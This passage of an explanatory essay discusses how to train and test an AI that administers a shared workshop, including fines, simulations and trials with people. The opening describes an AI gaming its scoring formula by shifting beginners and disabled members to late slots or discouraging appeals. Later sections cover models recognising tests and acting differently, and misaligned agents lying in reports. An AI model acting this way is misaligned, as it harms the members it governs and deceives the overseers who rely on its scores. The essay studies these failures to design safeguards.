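An AI could still exploit this formula. Suppose 40 sessions a week are the last of the day on their machines. The AI could move 40 of the members who cause delays into those slots, where an overrun makes nobody wait. The formula's total would fall from 1,050 to 450, which is better than lengthening the slots would achieve, and no member would lose a session. But the AI may simply have moved beginners and disabled members to the late evening. The owner could add a penalty for giving some groups worse slots than others, but the AI might then exploit something else the formula leaves out.

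The penalty for wrongful fines has a different flaw. If each wrongful fine loses the AI 100 points, the AI still gains by fining an innocent member if this prevents seven 15-minute delays, which would have lost it 105 points. A larger penalty only raises the number of delays that a wrongful fine must prevent before the AI gains from it. It would be better to reject any policy that exceeds a strict limit on wrongful fines, however well it does otherwise.

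In a simulation, the developer knows which members really overran and can count every wrongful fine, but in the real workshop, the owner learns of a wrongful fine mainly when somebody appeals. If the AI kept learning from a score there, it could improve the score by making appeals harder or by fining people who never complain. To guard against this, the owner would have to investigate a random sample of fines, including uncontested ones, and measure waiting times using records the AI can't edit. It would be safer to stop training before the AI takes charge of real people.

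### Fixed rules or trained judgement?

A developer also has to decide how much to leave to the AI's judgement. Fixed rules are predictable, easy to check and hard to argue with. OpenAI gave predictability as one reason for writing default instructions in 2025 instead of expecting a model to work everything out from general principles. Predictability also helps the people an AI administrator governs, because they can't plan around a penalty that depends on how the AI weighs several considerations on a given day.

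However, training a model to follow a rule can change how it behaves in cases the rule doesn't cover. Anthropic worries that if Claude were taught to always recommend professional help when somebody raises an emotional topic, even when that wouldn't help the person, it might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Similarly, an AI that had to fine members for ten-second overruns might learn that records matter more than people, and then become harsher in other decisions. Nobody has tested this on an AI administrator, but the possibility is still a reason to avoid training an AI to apply rules that defeat their own purpose.

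Relying on judgement has a weakness too, because people can talk an AI out of a good decision. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper sold tungsten cubes at a loss because employees kept pushing. A workshop AI that weighs every plea on its merits would favour members who write persuasively or use a chatbot to write for them.

It would be reasonable to set fixed rules for anything that protects members from the AI and let the AI use its judgement to interpret individual cases. The fixed rules would include the $40 maximum fine, the requirement that the owner approve suspensions, and the bans on reading private messages and penalising appeals. An exception to any of these would rarely do enough good to justify the risk. The AI would decide whether an excuse is plausible or whether several overruns have a common cause.

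The default for conflicts between rules also needs care. In 2025, OpenAI told its models to do nothing when two of its highest-level rules conflict. Doing nothing is usually right when an administrator is unsure about a fine, since the owner can impose it later. If a saw has lost its guard, though, waiting is a bad choice, so urgent dangers need a different default.

A model also needs hard practice cases to learn good judgement. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's specification have answers that several considerations support, so they don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. An example in which a polite first-time offender with a jammed machine escapes a fine has the same flaw, because the model can't tell which of the three facts mattered. Pairs of cases that differ in one fact would teach more. The developer could show the same overrun with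 and without an entry in the machine's fault log, where the decision should change, and then the same overrun explained politely and rudely, where it should stay the same.

### What training can't fix

Some failures have simpler and more reliable remedies than training. Luna's attendance policy had dropped out of its memory, and better values would not have restored it. Long chats can also lose information. OpenAI explains that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software cuts out part of it, and the user may not know which parts are still available to the model. The workshop should therefore keep the rules, each member's overruns and past warnings in a database, so that ordinary software can give the AI the relevant entries for each decision.

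According to KIberblick, OpenAI now wants its models to distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred, and not to treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. An AI administrator should apply both principles to its records. A note that a member said the saw jammed should influence a fine three months later, but a note that the member makes excuses should not. If the owner once asks the AI to go easy on a member after a bereavement, the AI shouldn't treat that as a request for permanent leniency.

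An AI that lacks initiative needs scheduled checks, like the automatic count of late arrivals that could have helped Luna. The workshop's software could run a check every Monday and make the AI give a reason for each decision. The owner would also have to read some of the reasons, in case the AI was excusing everybody.

Limited permissions are the best protection against drastic mistakes. If the booking software accepts a suspension only with a code that the owner enters, the AI can't suspend 120 members overnight, however bad its judgement. A member also can't talk the AI into revealing other people's records if it has no access to them. These limits hold even if training failed in a way nobody noticed, which matters because both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their models don't always behave as their documents describe.

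But permissions can't make an AI use its powers wisely. It could send 400 rude warnings without anyone's approval, or recommend so many poorly justified fines that the owner starts approving them unread. Every approval also takes some of the owner's time. The owner can let the AI act without approval only as far as it deserves to be trusted with small decisions, such as whether a member who was eight minutes late for the second time this month should get a fine or another reminder.

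## How could that judgement be tested?

Before letting the AI make small decisions alone, the owner needs to know how it judges single cases and how it behaves after months in charge. A matched-case test would help with the first by having the AI judge several versions of one case that differ in a single fact. A long simulation would help with the second by having the AI run a workshop while violations spread.

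Each test can catch failures that the other misses. Luna might have judged a written summary of 17 late arrivals sensibly, even though it forgot its own attendance policy in the shop. An AI that keeps overruns low for a year may be fining beginners more heavily than experienced members, and nobody would notice that from the weekly totals.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose a member overruns for the second time in 12 weeks and makes the next member wait 15 minutes. The machine is working, and the member gives no reason. On the workshop's ladder, the AI should propose a $20 fine. The tester then changes only one fact.

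| Fact | Changed version | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier offences | This is the member's first overrun | Send a warning |
| Harm | Nobody had booked the next slot | Impose no penalty |
| Excuse | The machine's fault log shows a jam | Impose no penalty |
| The rule | Most jobs on that machine take longer than the slot | Ask the owner about longer slots before fining anyone |
| Status | The member is a friend of the owner | Still propose a $20 fine |

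An AI that forgave everyone would get the harm and excuse cases right, and one that always proposed $20 would get the status case right, so the tester has to look at the AI's answers across all the cases. Five facts with two versions each make 32 combinations. Running all of them would also show whether the AI believes the owner's friends about a jam but demands proof from everyone else.

Posner and Saran tested GPT-4o this way with the war crimes appeal. They used the same 25 random seeds (numbers that largely fix a model's random choices) for all four versions of the case. But Spamann and Klöhn, who designed the case for human judges, changed more than one fact at once. The sympathetic general was a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so the judges' harsher treatment of the Serb could reflect his nationality as well as his lack of remorse.

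It is also hard to be sure that a fact is irrelevant. Posner and Saran accept that a judge might treat remorse as a clue to what the general intended. In the workshop, a friend of the owner might have had permission to stay late, so the case should say that this member didn't.

The effect of apologies needs its own test. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) compares the charges simulated jurors chose with and without a statement from the accused. Twelve American lay people also judged 25 of the cases. Like the simulated jurors, they leaned towards a more serious charge after reading the statement, most often because they took remorse as evidence of guilt. A tester who checked only whether apologies made the AI too lenient would miss cases where they made it harsher.

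Somebody also has to decide what the right answers are. Several people, including members, should judge the cases separately before the AI sees them. If they disagree about a case, the tester should accept any answer that a fair number of them gave.

### Letting violations spread

A long simulation can test whether the AI would notice a violation on its own, which matched cases can't do because they present the violation to it. The simulation might start with eight ordinary weeks, with about 20 accidental overruns a week. The tester then slows down the saw without telling the AI. Members who use the saw start to stay late and others copy them, until there are more overruns than the owner's 30 reviews can cover.

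A good administrator would notice the rise in overruns within a week or two, check that it is real, and trace it to one machine. It would ask for a repair and use the ladder for members who stay late for other reasons. Once overruns had fallen, it would stop the general notices and let old overruns expire. An AI that kept pursuing members as hard as before would have learned to increase enforcement but not to reduce it.

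The tester should vary the cause of the rise in overruns between runs, because otherwise an AI that always blamed the saw would pass. In some runs, only the way overruns are recorded should change, and in others a few members should cause the whole rise. If members can report each other, some should lie in their reports, as the misaligned agents did when Ye and Steinhardt compared reporting mechanisms. For comparison, other runs should have an administrator that does nothing, because overruns sometimes fall without intervention.

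Runs also have to be long enough to show whether a sanction stopped the offender. Akkil and colleagues let their simulated towns run for 15 days of real time, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues could run theirs for only two or three simulated days. In their third study, only eight of 57 sanctions seemed to stop the offender, and seven of those came in the last two hours of a run, leaving little time to offend again. The workshop's ladder counts overruns for 12 weeks, so a simulation should continue for at least 12 weeks after the AI's last fine.

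### Testing the rules along with the model

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* is a position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They want researchers to test the "model-in-institution", because models that behave well individually can still do harm together. Their proposed tests would vary the model, the task, the shared resources, the mix of agents, how rules are enforced and how breakdowns are repaired. They also distinguish a sanction from the features that make it understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. The proposal is for groups of AI agents, so researchers would still have to adapt it to an AI that governs people.

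In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) shows how much the rules can matter. Three AI agents had to put enough into a common fund, and a rule determined who would be eliminated if they fell short. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models and five rules. For each model, changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro but the most dangerous for four other models.

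Even the wording made a difference. When the rule given to GPT-5.1 named the agent that would lose, that agent was eliminated in 81% of games, up from 22%, although the payoffs were identical. Supporting software matters too. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same software raised one model to the top score on one measure and left another model's score unchanged.

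The owner should therefore test the AI with the workshop's real rules, database and limit of 30 reviews, and repeat the test after changing the model or rewriting the rules. Luna's main weakness would have stayed hidden if the attendance policy had been pasted into every test question.

### What to measure

| Measure | What to record in the workshop | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful sanctions | Share of excusable overruns that led to a fine or suspension | Both |
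| Missed violations | Share of harmful, inexcusable overruns without an effective response | Both |
| Fit of severity to harm | Whether penalties rise with the time another member had to wait | Matched cases |
| Consistency | How often the AI decides the same case differently, or changes its answer because of an irrelevant fact | Matched cases |
| Delay | Time from the start of the rise to the AI's first useful response, and from each overrun to its penalty | Long simulation |
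| Reversibility | Share of mistaken penalties that the AI or owner fully undid, and how long this took | Long simulation |
| Referral to humans | Share of cases needing the owner that reached the owner, and share of referrals that were unnecessary | Both |
| Compliance after enforcement is withdrawn | Harmful overruns in the 12 weeks after fines stop | Long simulation |

An AI could do well on any one of these by doing badly on another. For example, if it referred every case to the owner, it would impose no wrongful fines itself but would use up the owner's week.

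A single combined score can hide what went wrong. Hyland-Wood and colleagues called a town stable if at least half the agents survived, a vote passed on the last day and crime stayed within a set limit. In their first study, whenever the software enforced that limit, towns failed only because too many agents died or no vote passed. The score therefore reflected the towns' economy more than crime.

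### What happens when enforcement stops?

*PAVE* includes a small test of whether compliance lasts. Simulated agents fled a burning café while traffic officers held them back at some junctions. The next day, with the fire out and the officers gone, agents commuting through the area broke traffic rules at 4% to 9% of opportunities, about the same as the 3% to 8% after a fire without officers. *PAVE* concludes that the officers' effect didn't persist, although its literature review describes the deterrent influence of officers as lasting.

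This test was unlikely to detect a lasting effect. The fire and the officers disappeared together, so the agents no longer had a good reason to break the rules. *PAVE* also instructs its agents to comply unless an emergency justifies a violation, whether or not they have met an officer. And it tests the governed agents, so no AI administrator had to decide when to stop enforcing the rules.

A better test would stop enforcement while staying late was still worth $8 to members. Once the AI has brought overruns down to 20 a week, the tester could end all fines in half of the simulated workshops and tell their members. If overruns then rose only in those workshops, the fines had been keeping them down, and the owner would know that the fines have to continue. If overruns stayed low everywhere, the AI had probably fixed the cause, or members had got used to leaving on time.

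### Which mistakes are worse?

Suppose a matched-case test contains 100 culpable overruns, which deserve a fine, and 100 excusable ones, which don't. A strict model fines members for 95 of the culpable overruns and 40 of the excusable ones. A lenient model fines them for 40 of the culpable overruns and 5 of the excusable ones.

| | Strict model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed violations | 5 | 60 |
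| Wrongful fines | 40 | 5 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 155 (77.5%) | 135 (67.5%) |
| Cost if a wrongful fine counts three times | 125 | 75 |

The strict model is more accurate, but accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If a wrongful fine is three times as bad as a missed violation, the cost is

cost = missed violations + 3 × wrongful fines

The weighted error total is 5 + 120 = 125 for the strict model and 60 + 15 = 75 for the lenient one. The lenient model has the lower total whenever a wrongful fine is weighted more than about 1.6 times as heavily as a missed violation.

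The result also depends on the mix of cases. When the workshop has 120 overruns a week, perhaps 100 are deliberate and 20 are accidents. At the same error rates, the strict model would miss 5 violations and wrongly fine 8 members, while the lenient model would miss 60 and wrongly fine one. If a wrongful fine counts as three missed violations, the weighted error total is 29 for the strict model and 63 for the lenient one. A tester should therefore publish both error rates so that each operator can apply them to its own mix of cases.

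The strict model has the lower cost but still fines eight innocent members. The owner could therefore also set a limit, such as wrongly fining no more than 5% of members with a good excuse. The strict model would exceed that limit because it fines 40% of them, however many there are.

The owner should set the weight and the limit before seeing any scores, and should first consult the members, since both kinds of mistake harm them. A developer that set the weight could choose one that made its own model win. On their poster, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that humans should have a say in the values built into AI institutions as long as humans bear the consequences. For a welfare agency, the legislature should set the limits, since claimants can't go elsewhere and the agency may profit from penalties, as Michigan's did.

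### Identical runs, different results

Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town had 2, 13, 33, 89 and 123 crimes in five runs with identical rules. If a different AI administrator had governed each run, one would have looked far better than another, even though chance alone can produce that difference.

Results vary on shorter tasks too. In the 60,000 AI agent runs analysed in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), success rates based on one attempt per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even at the setting that is supposed to minimise randomness. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between set-ups explained 46% of the variation in scores, and the rest was variation between repeated runs of the same set-up. At that rate, a tester would have to average about 11 runs of each set-up for differences between set-ups to explain 90% of the variation in the averages.

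*Business Arena* (2026), which tests AI agents in a simulated marketplace, reached 89% with five runs and 94% with ten. All those runs used the same market, so they can't show whether the ranking would hold in another. The workshop's tester should therefore vary the members and machines as well as repeat each run.

Rare mistakes need far more cases. If an AI wrongly suspends nobody in 100 cases, its true error rate could still be about 3%.

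### Models that recognise a test

An AI may also realise that the workshop isn't real. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested was the company's best at this.

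A model that recognises a test might behave more carefully than usual, more harshly because no real member will suffer, or no differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which models that mentioned being in a test often behaved more safely, and other research in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A tester therefore can't assume that an AI hasn't recognised the test and changed its behaviour just because it never mentions one.

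*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test. More realistic tests may be harder for a model to recognise. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, mentions some agent records that none of the models in the study could reliably tell from real coding sessions. A workshop test could use real bookings and messages, with the members' permission and without their names.

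### Simulated members who don't react like people

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared people with simulated players running on Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. Both played ten rounds of a game with a common fund. People contributed less as the game went on, while the simulated players' contributions stayed flat or rose. The simulated players also kept contributing when told that a round was the last.

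Other simulated players can stop contributing if nobody punishes them. In a similar game in *Bias Cascade* (2026), punishment led to higher final contributions in every repeated run. In one run without punishment, players went from contributing 46% of what they had to contributing nothing. With punishment, contributions rose to 56% and stayed there, and nobody had to punish again after the start. An administrator tested on Teo's players would therefore appear to succeed by doing nothing, while one tested on the players in *Bias Cascade* would appear to solve the problem permanently with one early fine.

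*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists 15 studies that compared AI agents with people in strategic situations, and each found at least one measurable difference. In one simulated market, the AI agents varied less than people do. This could matter a great deal in the workshop, because overruns are more likely to get stuck at a high level if members all gain about the same from staying late. A simulation whose members are too alike could therefore make strict enforcement look more necessary than it is.

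The tester should use several kinds of simulated members and first check them against the workshop's records, for example by comparing how real and simulated members reacted to the first month of fines. If the best policy depends on the kind of simulated member, only a trial with people can settle which is best.

### A trial with people

The trial should begin where mistakes do the least harm. For the first few months, the AI could record what it would do about each real overrun while the owner decides every case as usual. This would reveal many wrongful fines before anyone had to pay them, but it wouldn't show how members react to an AI's decisions.

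Researchers could pay volunteers to share a virtual machine for several weeks, with a few dollars at stake. They would randomly assign each group an AI or a human administrator with the same rules and powers. Because members of a group copy each other, they would have to compare whole groups, so 400 volunteers in groups of ten would give only 40 independent results.

The test could then move to real workshops, where the AI could at first only send warnings and later propose fines. Humans would control suspensions throughout. The test would need several workshops, some without an AI, because overruns in a single workshop might fall for reasons unrelated to the AI.

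Participants would have to know that an AI governs them, what it can do to them and what it records. They should be able to leave the trial without losing their membership. Employees and benefit claimants can't refuse as freely, so they should not be the first participants. The researchers would also need money to refund wrongful fines and to compensate members who had to wait because the trial let overruns spread.

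Someone independent of both the developer and the owner should hear appeals and be able to stop the trial. This person would check a random sample of all decisions, including fines that nobody contested and overruns that the AI excused. The researchers should publish the stopping rule in advance, such as ending the trial if more than 5% of the sampled fines are wrongful. They should also keep counting overruns for 12 weeks after the last fine and report results for every workshop that started, including any that dropped out.
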